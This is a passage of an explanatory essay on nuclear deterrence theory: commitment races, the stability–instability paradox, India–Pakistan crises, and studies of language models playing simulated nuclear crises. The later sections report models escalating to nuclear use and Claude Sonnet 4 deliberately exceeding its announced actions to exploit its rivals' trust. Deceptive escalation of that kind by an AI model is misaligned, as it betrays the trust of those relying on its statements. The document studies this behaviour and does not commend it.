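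Another reply is that a rational agent should ignore commitments made to exploit it. If Red knew that Blue would drive straight at anyone who threw out the steering wheel to win, Red would have no reason to throw it out. But once the wheel was gone, Blue would do better to swerve, so Blue would have to bind itself in advance to driving straight. The policy is therefore another commitment, and it fails to deter Red if Red commits without knowing about it.

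A 2025 online essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, suggested that an agent could resist such influence by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster.

One way to limit the damage is to refuse an excessive demand only some of the time. In the territorial example, suppose war would leave Red 1,000 worse off. If Blue refuses Red's demand for 62.5 with a probability of about 1.2 per cent, Red gets an average of only 50 by making it (0.988 × 62.5 − 0.012 × 1,000, allowing for rounding). Red then gains nothing by asking for more than Blue considers fair. If Red makes the demand anyway, war is unlikely rather than certain. The worse war would be, the smaller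 the chance of refusal Blue needs. But as with Schelling's roulette box, this works only if Blue cannot overrule the random result.

Conditional commitments could prevent the overlap. Red might bind itself to accept the split halfway between the two sides' standards, 56.25 for Red and 43.75 for Blue, provided that Blue did the same. The conditions would have to be compatible. If each system committed to compromise only after the other had done so, both would wait forever. A delay before commitments became binding would give both sides time to find and fix such conflicts.

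All of this would require verified transparency, which raises the same difficulties as proving that an automatic system would retaliate. Each side would also have to prove that it had made no secret commitment elsewhere. A rival that failed to prove this might be hiding a commitment to drive straight, and if even a 1 per cent chance of that would make the other side give way, the rival would have a reason to leave the doubt unresolved.

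## Would very stable deterrence make smaller conflicts more common?

If two rivals avoid all of these dangers, and each is confident that the other will never start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight in smaller ways. The stability–instability paradox is the claim that making all-out war less likely makes smaller conflicts more likely. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart suggested in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb would have this effect, as Krepon recounts in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that if the threat of retaliation keeps both sides from starting an all-out nuclear war, both can fight below that level more safely.

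The idea worried American strategists because they believed the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, and the United States was unlikely to sacrifice its own cities to save France or Germany. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) describes how the United States responded by deliberately making escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a tripwire, along with short-range nuclear weapons that an invading army would either capture or provoke someone into firing.

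Robert Jervis agreed that stable nuclear deterrence could make smaller conflicts more likely. But he argued that any conflict could still escalate, because a nuclear war could start through inadvertence or loss of control even if neither side chose it. If Red values a border raid at 5 and a nuclear war at −1,000, a chance of escalation above about 0.5 per cent is enough to deter the raid. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books sceptical that nuclear weapons bring peace, finds that even their arguments support the idea that the risk of inadvertent escalation restrains war.

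The paradox should therefore be strongest between rivals who can control escalation. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) lists this as one of two conditions for the paradox, along with neither side having much reason to use nuclear weapons first. Perfectly rational rivals with survivable forces would come closer to meeting both conditions than human governments do.

### A model of the paradox

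In the draft paper *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) modeled the argument as a game. Two states, Red and Blue, have a dispute, and both know how much a conventional war would harm each of them. Red first decides whether to start one. If Red doesn't, Blue decides whether to start one. If either state starts a war, both then choose at the same moment whether to launch a nuclear first strike.

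The main parameter, b, is the probability that a state wins a nuclear war if it strikes first. It is close to 1 if the strike would destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons. The value of striking first is

b − C(1 − b)

where C is the cost of a nuclear war to a state whose first strike fails completely. Suppose that Red now has 0.4 of the disputed prize and a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a conventional war, which would cost each side 0.1. If C is 10, Red's options have these values:

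| Red's option | Blue's second strike is reliable (Red's b is 0.6) | Blue's second strike is doubtful (Red's b is 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fight a conventional war | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strike first with nuclear weapons | −3.4 | 0.67 |

If both Blue and Red have reliable second strikes, Red starts a conventional war and neither side uses nuclear weapons. If Blue's second strike is doubtful, Red would want to launch a nuclear first strike once a war had begun. Blue can foresee this and would rather launch its weapons than lose them, which gives Red another reason to launch. Both states would prefer peace to a nuclear war in which both launch at once, so neither starts the conventional war. The same is true if Red's second strike is the doubtful one.

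The peace in the right-hand column depends on the model's questionable rule that a state can launch a nuclear attack only after a conventional war has begun, when its rival is ready to launch too. Red would gain more from a surprise nuclear attack than from peace, so without that rule, the weakness that prevents a conventional war might cause a nuclear one.

The game also has an equilibrium in which nobody ever fights, because each state expects any challenge to lead to a nuclear attack. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have in fact fought many small conflicts. Finally, the states in the game cannot bargain, although in the example any settlement that gave Red between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize would be better for both than a conventional war. Kroenig and Trager also discuss a case in which Blue could satisfy Red with a concession but would rather fight a conventional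 war, perhaps because of its public commitments. A nuclear disadvantage might then lead Blue to concede.

### Do stable pairs fight more?

Kroenig and Trager tested the prediction on pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, and counted disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force:

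| | Years observed, all pairs | Years with a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Stable pairs | 306 | 32 (10 per cent) |
| Unstable pairs | 318 | 14 (4 per cent) |

Stability was associated with a rise of about 950 per cent in the probability of a dispute, after controlling for distance, trade, democracy and conventional strength. For an otherwise average pair of states, that is an increase from about 1 in 2,000 a year to 1 in 200. The direction of the effect is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly probability runs from almost zero to 0.4 per cent for an unstable pair, and from almost zero to 3.4 per cent for a stable pair.

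With only 46 disputes, a few cases could change the result considerably. The measure of stability is also crude, because a state that can reach its rival's capital may still lose its weapons in a first strike. Both the stable and unstable groups include pairs of countries with little reason to fight each other, such as Britain and France, which count as stable from 1960, and Britain and India, which count as unstable because Indian weapons could not reach Britain.

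Hostile states might also build better nuclear forces because they expect disputes, which would make stability look like the cause of those disputes. When Kroenig and Trager tried to allow for this, their estimate of the increase in disputes fell to about 400 per cent. They also report that the relationship held when they left out the US-Soviet and India-Pakistan pairs. But their table lists 624 observations for both the full sample and this smaller one, so at least one figure must be wrong. The test is modest evidence that stable pairs have more disputes, and poor evidence of how many more. Bell and Macdonald note that other studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end.

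### The opposite argument from South Asia

Kapur argues that the paradox cannot explain Pakistan's attacks on Indian territory. In Cold War Europe, the side that Western governments expected to attack was the stronger one in conventional forces. In South Asia, Pakistan wants to change the borders of Kashmir, but India would win a long conventional war. If nuclear escalation were very unlikely, India could respond to a small attack with a full-scale invasion. Pakistan is therefore safer attacking when a full-scale war might turn nuclear:

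| | The stronger side wants change | The weaker side wants change |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear escalation is very unlikely | Encourages attack (Cold War Europe) | Discourages attack |
| A full-scale war might turn nuclear | Discourages attack | Encourages limited attack (South Asia) |

The danger must not be too great, because Pakistan would also hold back if even a small attack were likely to cause a nuclear war at once.

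In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. They occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. India fought to recover the land but ruled out a full-scale war and avoided deliberate use of air power across the border, according to The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon*. More than 1,000 soldiers died before Pakistan withdrew under an agreement the United States brokered.

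The political scientist Šumit Ganguly considers Kargil a close match for the stability–instability paradox, since the war stayed limited. Kapur replies that the paradox should have emboldened India as well. In 2004, Benazir Bhutto, a former Pakistani prime minister, told Kapur that senior officers had believed since about 1989 that India could not answer Pakistan's support for Kashmiri insurgents with conventional war. Jalil Jilani, a Pakistani foreign ministry official, told him the same year that the chance of a conflict getting "out of hand" had deterred India. These later accounts are weaker evidence than what the two countries did at the time. Pakistani leaders also counted on a local military advantage and on foreign support that never came.

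After Kargil, Indian officials began to suspect that Pakistan was exaggerating the nuclear danger. George Fernandes, a former defence minister, told Kapur that India would survive a nuclear exchange but Pakistan might be "completely wiped out". Pearls and Irritations' *India–Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence* describes how India's responses to later militant attacks reached further, from Pakistani-held Kashmir in 2016 to Balakot, just inside Pakistan proper, in 2019, and to the Pakistani heartland of Punjab in 2025.

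The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan followed an attack on 22 April that killed 27 people in Indian-held Kashmir, most of them tourists, according to the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*. On the night of 6–7 May, India struck at least nine sites that it said militants were using. The two countries then exchanged missile and drone attacks until President Trump announced a ceasefire on 10 May. The Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* interprets the fighting as an example of the stability-instability paradox, because nuclear weapons may have prevented a major war while making minor ones more common, but *Escalation Gone Meta* warns that high alert levels leave little margin for error in future conflicts.

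Kapur's argument explains Pakistan's boldness and India's restraint in 1999 better than Snyder's does. Snyder's explains India's growing boldness since then, if Indian leaders have come to think that limited strikes won't lead to nuclear war. But there have been too few crises to tell this explanation apart from others, such as better missiles and drones or changes in Indian politics.

### More force brings more risk

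In a later model of brinkmanship, Powell lets a challenger choose how much military power to use. More power improves its chance of winning but also increases the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that Red wants a province worth 30 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If Red commits a fraction f of its army, it wins with probability f, and the chance of nuclear war is k × f². Ignoring other costs, Red's expected gain is

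30f − 1,000kf²

| k | Best share of the army for Red to commit | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | All of it | 1.5 per cent |
| 0.03 | Half | 0.75 per cent |
| 0.15 | A tenth | 0.15 per cent |

Powell equates a less stable nuclear balance with a sharper trade-off between power and risk (a higher k here). He finds that a less stable balance makes high-level conflict less likely and low-level conflict more likely. Very stable deterrence might therefore lead to larger conventional wars, not just more raids and skirmishes.

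Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, questions whether more force always brings more risk. In his model, the danger of accidental nuclear war grows with the length of the fighting, and overwhelming force can end the fighting sooner. If the risk is 2 per cent per month, an evenly matched war that lasts a month on average has about a 2 per cent chance of turning nuclear, while one that a much stronger side finishes in 11 days has a 0.7 per cent chance. Schram suggests that the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution so quickly in 1956 partly to limit this risk, though he acknowledges that it had other reasons.

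Schram also finds that a higher risk of accidental escalation makes war less common. He counts automated launch systems among the sources of that risk. But some wars are avoided because the defender gives in. If neither side cares much about the territory, the defender may be unwilling to risk nuclear war over it, and the challenger can take it without a fight.

### What would superintelligent rivals do?

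Superintelligent rivals with secure forces might know exactly how far they could push each other. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional force work against a nuclear-armed rival only if the force can succeed without raising the risk of escalation beyond what the challenger will tolerate. Sabotage, cyberattacks and proxy forces might meet that condition more often if a superintelligence planned them.

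Suppose that Blue will go to war if Red's sabotage does more than 20 units of damage a year, but Red knows only that the limit is somewhere between 10 and 30. Red gains half a unit from each unit of damage and would lose 1,000 units in a war. Red stops at 10, because one more unit would bring a 5 per cent chance of war. If Red then learns the exact limit, it can do almost 20 units of damage without starting a war, nearly twice as much as when it was uncertain.

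If Blue does the same to Red, each gains 10 and loses 20 every year, so both would be better off if they stopped. Accurate knowledge of each other would help them see this, and it would remove private information, one of the main obstacles to a bargain. Schram notes that fully informed states that could bargain would not fight if they had no commitment problem.

Whether they settle therefore depends largely on their ability to keep a bargain. Stable deterrence might help, because a victim of sabotage survives and can retaliate, unlike a gunslinger in Fearon's example who wrongly trusts his rival. If Red broke the agreement, it would gain 10 in the first year, then lose 10 in each later year once Blue had noticed and responded. Red would keep the agreement if it valued each year more than half as much as the one before. If Blue took ten years to discover the sabotage, Red would have to value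 each year more than about 93 per cent as much as the one before. Covert attacks that are hard to trace are therefore the most likely to continue.

The bargain would also be harder to keep if control of the disputed asset changed the balance of power. Red might accept a smaller share of a market but refuse to give up computing capacity that would let Blue make larger demands later.

Even rivals that understood each other perfectly might not control everyone who fought for them. Red could plan to do 19 units of damage through a proxy with its own goals, and the proxy might do 25. If Red aimed lower to allow for this, the proxy's unpredictability would give Blue some of the protection that Red's own uncertainty had provided before.

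## How do language models behave in simulated crises?

Researchers have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary nuclear states. The models are imperfect stand-ins for superintelligent rivals because they make reasoning errors and learned about strategy mostly from human writing. Still, some of their behaviour results from the situation they were placed in, and a better reasoner might respond to it the same way.

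In 2022 an AI system called Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It combined a language model with separate software for strategic reasoning. Two years later Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested ordinary language models in wargames between invented nations. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises the study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, reports that most of those models escalated, often suddenly, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to both language models and national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. All these systems are now several generations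 old.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes a tournament between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides, Alpha and Beta, were fictional states loosely based on the superpowers around 1960. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

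On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

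Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. The program reported the accident to that model but not to its rival.

The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation:

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
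|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical use here means a limited strike on a military target. The column may overstate how often models made such strikes. Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike, so a model that made the threat without firing anything would still be counted. Payne notes that on three occasions a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

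No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring rules could explain this more simply, because a model that conceded while its rival escalated would lose territory and get nothing in return.

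### What the 95 per cent figure means

Press coverage of the tournament left many readers thinking that the models had used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, according to an online critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. Payne's paper first gives the figure for mutual nuclear signalling, meaning games in which both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. It later gives the same figure for games in which at least one side reached the level of tactical use. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline and quotes Payne using the second.

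Both figures refer to 20 of the 21 games, not to a share of decisions. According to the critique, actions at or above tactical use made up at most 11 per cent of any model's choices. A modest rate per decision can produce a very high rate per game. An average game had about 16 turns, with two decisions in each. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching at least tactical use, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one such decision (1 − 0.9³¹).

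### Deadlines and accidents

Nine games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game Gemini 3 Flash wrote that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted that it would only make another threat.

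This difference is unlikely to be luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among those twelve games, the chance of all six being in games with deadlines would have been only 3 per cent. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects. The open-ended games concerned wavering allies or a shift in power. The games with deadlines included a winner-takes-all race for minerals, a plot to overthrow the government, and an expected nuclear attack. The instructions for the last stated that failing to act pre-emptively meant "certain destruction". Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 had backed down in early rounds of that scenario without an enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures.

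A perfectly rational player might change in the same way, even with plenty of time to think. Suppose Red is losing, and a nuclear strike would give it a 50 per cent chance of winning. With many turns left, it has a 60 per cent chance of recovering by other means, so it waits. On the last turn it has no other way to recover, so it strikes if it cares only about winning. If it considered using nuclear weapons more than half as bad as losing, it would accept defeat.

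GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Both of its all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, once after it chose a final nuclear warning and once after it chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the program raised by three steps to an attack on cities. Gemini 3 Flash made the only deliberate all-out attack, on the fourth turn of the scenario in which both sides expected a nuclear attack.

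The critique argues that Claude Sonnet 4's clean record was partly luck, and a rough calculation supports this. Claude reached the level of threatening cities, two steps below all-out war, ten times. Suppose each threat carried a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and that accidental jumps of one, two and three steps were equally likely. The chance of at least one threat becoming an all-out war would then have been about 50 per cent. The critique also points out that both games ended as soon as GPT-5.2's accidents happened, so the victims had no chance to retaliate.

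### Did nuclear threats work?

Rivals rarely backed down after a model used nuclear weapons. Payne counted 28 moves at or above the level of tactical use that were followed by another turn, and the rival de-escalated after only four of them, or 14 per cent. (Elsewhere in the paper he gives the rate as 18 per cent.) When he included signals and lesser threats, the rate was 25 per cent. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," said Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked with Rivera on the 2024 study, quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

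Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but these figures are weak evidence for that. They include no baseline for how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened. They also measure only whether a threat made a rival retreat during a fight. A game that starts in the middle of a crisis can't show how often deterrence would have prevented one. Achen and Snidal made the same objection to studies of human crises.

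Payne also reports that high mutual credibility, when each side believes the other will do what it says, sped up conflict. His main evidence is a game that Claude Sonnet 4 played against itself, which turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, each side also found the other highly credible, and the game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash, which didn't trust each other, turned nuclear on the first turn. Three games with three models aren't enough to separate the effect of credibility from the effect of the model. They do show that credibility alone is not enough for peace, which also depends on what each side believes the other is willing to do.

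Claude in particular used its credibility. Its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once it was choosing nuclear actions, it usually went further than it had announced. Its rivals could see this record but did not adjust to it. Gemini 3 Flash was unpredictable at every level and described this as a deliberate tool, an example of the rationality of irrationality. It won only four of its twelve games against the other models.

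The accident rule affected 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so. Rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. The new US–China channel for AI incidents would do little good if both sides behaved this way. However, staying silent may have been sensible, because rivals had little reason to believe that an escalation was an accident just because the other side said so.

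### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI built a benchmark that covers many more situations than Payne's tournament, but the models don't face an opponent. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which real country made the decision and added sentences to the scenarios, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

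In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose a nuclear option least often, 8 per cent of the time, and GLM, from China's Zhipu, did so most often, 23 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

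The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

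The researchers used a setting that lets a model's answers vary, so some randomness was to be expected. A perfectly rational adviser would give the same answer each time unless two options were equally good or it wanted to stop a rival from predicting its choice, and these questions had no such rival.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were deciding for than on the wording. On average, they chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap could reflect bias or real differences in nuclear policy. Adding sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate for three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

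Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios have no correct answers and that they did not ask human experts the same questions. They also left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation cases, usually to combine the existing options or attach conditions to them.

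### Thinking in Japanese

A change that should not affect a perfect reasoner can strongly affect a language model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game about control of a resource. The state's rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a nuclear strike guaranteed victory at no risk. The instructions told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered each version 30 times.

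For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results depended heavily on the language:

| Position of the nuclear-armed state | Launched when asked in English | Launched when asked in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with its rival | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

Running the simulation in Japanese also reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53 to 13 per cent when its side was winning easily. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language, so the effect seems to occur only in models that already often choose not to launch.

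Touchent then tested whether the language of the question or of the reasoning was responsible. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning easily and the question was in English, it launched 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese more often mentioned moral costs or the loss of human life. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have influenced the model, but could not inspect the training data to check.

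The victim in the experiment could not retaliate, so the experiment does not test deterrence between nuclear powers, and any restraint must have come from something other than fear of retaliation. Even telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so a government could not safely predict a model's behaviour from its answers to one version of a question.

### Do the games invite escalation?

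Three explanations for the escalation compete. It might come from the models' own dispositions, from the texts they learned from, or from the games.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour the second explanation. Published writing on nuclear strategy is much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between AI systems show how those systems behave, not how humans would behave in a crisis. This is a serious objection to using the games to predict human wars, but it matters less for predicting how machines would behave.

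In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that models escalate because of how the wargames are designed. At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they ran a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so the evidence is suggestive at best. They propose running a single model several hundred times while varying only its goals and how it chooses its moves.

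A comparison of the three larger experiments also points to the importance of the set-up, because all three included GPT-5.2:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it reached or recommended nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real country, with no opponent or score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | Competes for territory over up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
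| Payne, games with deadlines | Must be ahead by a fixed turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Is expected to win, and the rival cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because a game contains many decisions. But they differ far too much to support a simple claim that GPT-5.2 is either peaceful or aggressive.

Tests of newer models raise the same problem. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which two models fight each other in a strategy game, includes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It reports a nuclear rate of 78 per cent among matches with consistent rules, but withdraws an earlier description of this as a "failure of deterrence", because the game's mechanics largely explained it. Most models built a missile silo and launched as soon as they were ready, partly because a conventional win required a more complicated plan. No losing model, even with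 a working silo, launched early for fear that its rival was about to. That is mildly reassuring about pre-emptive attacks, but even a launch that missed would have ended the game.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the instructions emphasised coercion. These models are newer than the ones Payne tested, but their behaviour still depended on how the researchers framed the task.

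Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. In his own simulations, he gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, and makes it weigh escalation against restraint. One scenario is a war over Taiwan in 2030. Across hundreds of runs, nuclear use tended to occur when a state was about to lose a regional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay reports no rates, so it is hard to tell how much safer his simulated leaders were than Payne's. His results partly agree with Payne's, since imminent defeat encouraged nuclear use in both.

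In his paper, Payne anticipated the criticism that the Cold War setting had primed the models to act like Cold War leaders. Each model played both sides, and its style stayed much the same on either one. Given identical instructions, one model escalated quickly while another held back. This is good evidence against the claim that the setting dictated the results, but it doesn't show how the same models would behave under different scoring rules.

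Payne is more concerned about models that advise human strategists than about chatbots launching missiles. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an article for his university, he argues that deception and sudden changes in a model's risk-taking matter wherever the stakes are high. He also accepts that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding.

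### Which behaviour would better reasoners share?

Some of the models' failures were errors that better reasoning should remove. A perfect reasoner would not change its recommendation because it was thinking in Japanese, unless the language also changed its goals. It also would not repeat history regardless of circumstances. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

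Whether a model should interpret a rival's unexpected escalation as an accident depends on how often that rival deliberately escalates further than it announced. Suppose that 10 per cent of a rival's nuclear moves are accidents, and that it deliberately exceeds its announcements in 60 per cent of the rest, roughly as Claude Sonnet 4 did. If it escalates further than it announced, the chance that this was an accident is only about 16 per cent (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6)). If the rival deliberately exceeded its announcements only 10 per cent of the time, the chance would be about 53 per cent. It was therefore reasonable to assume that Claude's escalations were deliberate, but a perfect reasoner would have attributed a more honest rival's escalations to accidents more often than the models did.

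Other behaviour follows from the incentives, and more capable models might be better at it. A player that cares only about winning has good reason to take greater risks just before a deadline, and to build trust while little is at stake and betray it later. Betraying trust in this way worked for Claude in open-ended games partly because its rivals didn't learn from its record. A perfectly rational rival would notice the pattern, or expect it from the start, and stop relying on Claude's announcements. Two such players might deceive each other less often, but they might also be less able to believe each other's messages.

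A model may also hold back because of its goals. In Touchent's experiment, launching was the best way to win. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning easily and answered in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. This doesn't prove that moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model might have produced both together. But a more intelligent system that cared only about winning would launch every time.

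Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's reluctance to escalate came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records. If he is right, the training made GPT-5.2 less willing to escalate but didn't stop it from escalating when it faced certain defeat. A rival that had seen GPT-5.2 play only open-ended games would have had good evidence that attacking it was safe, but would have been wrong in a game with a deadline.
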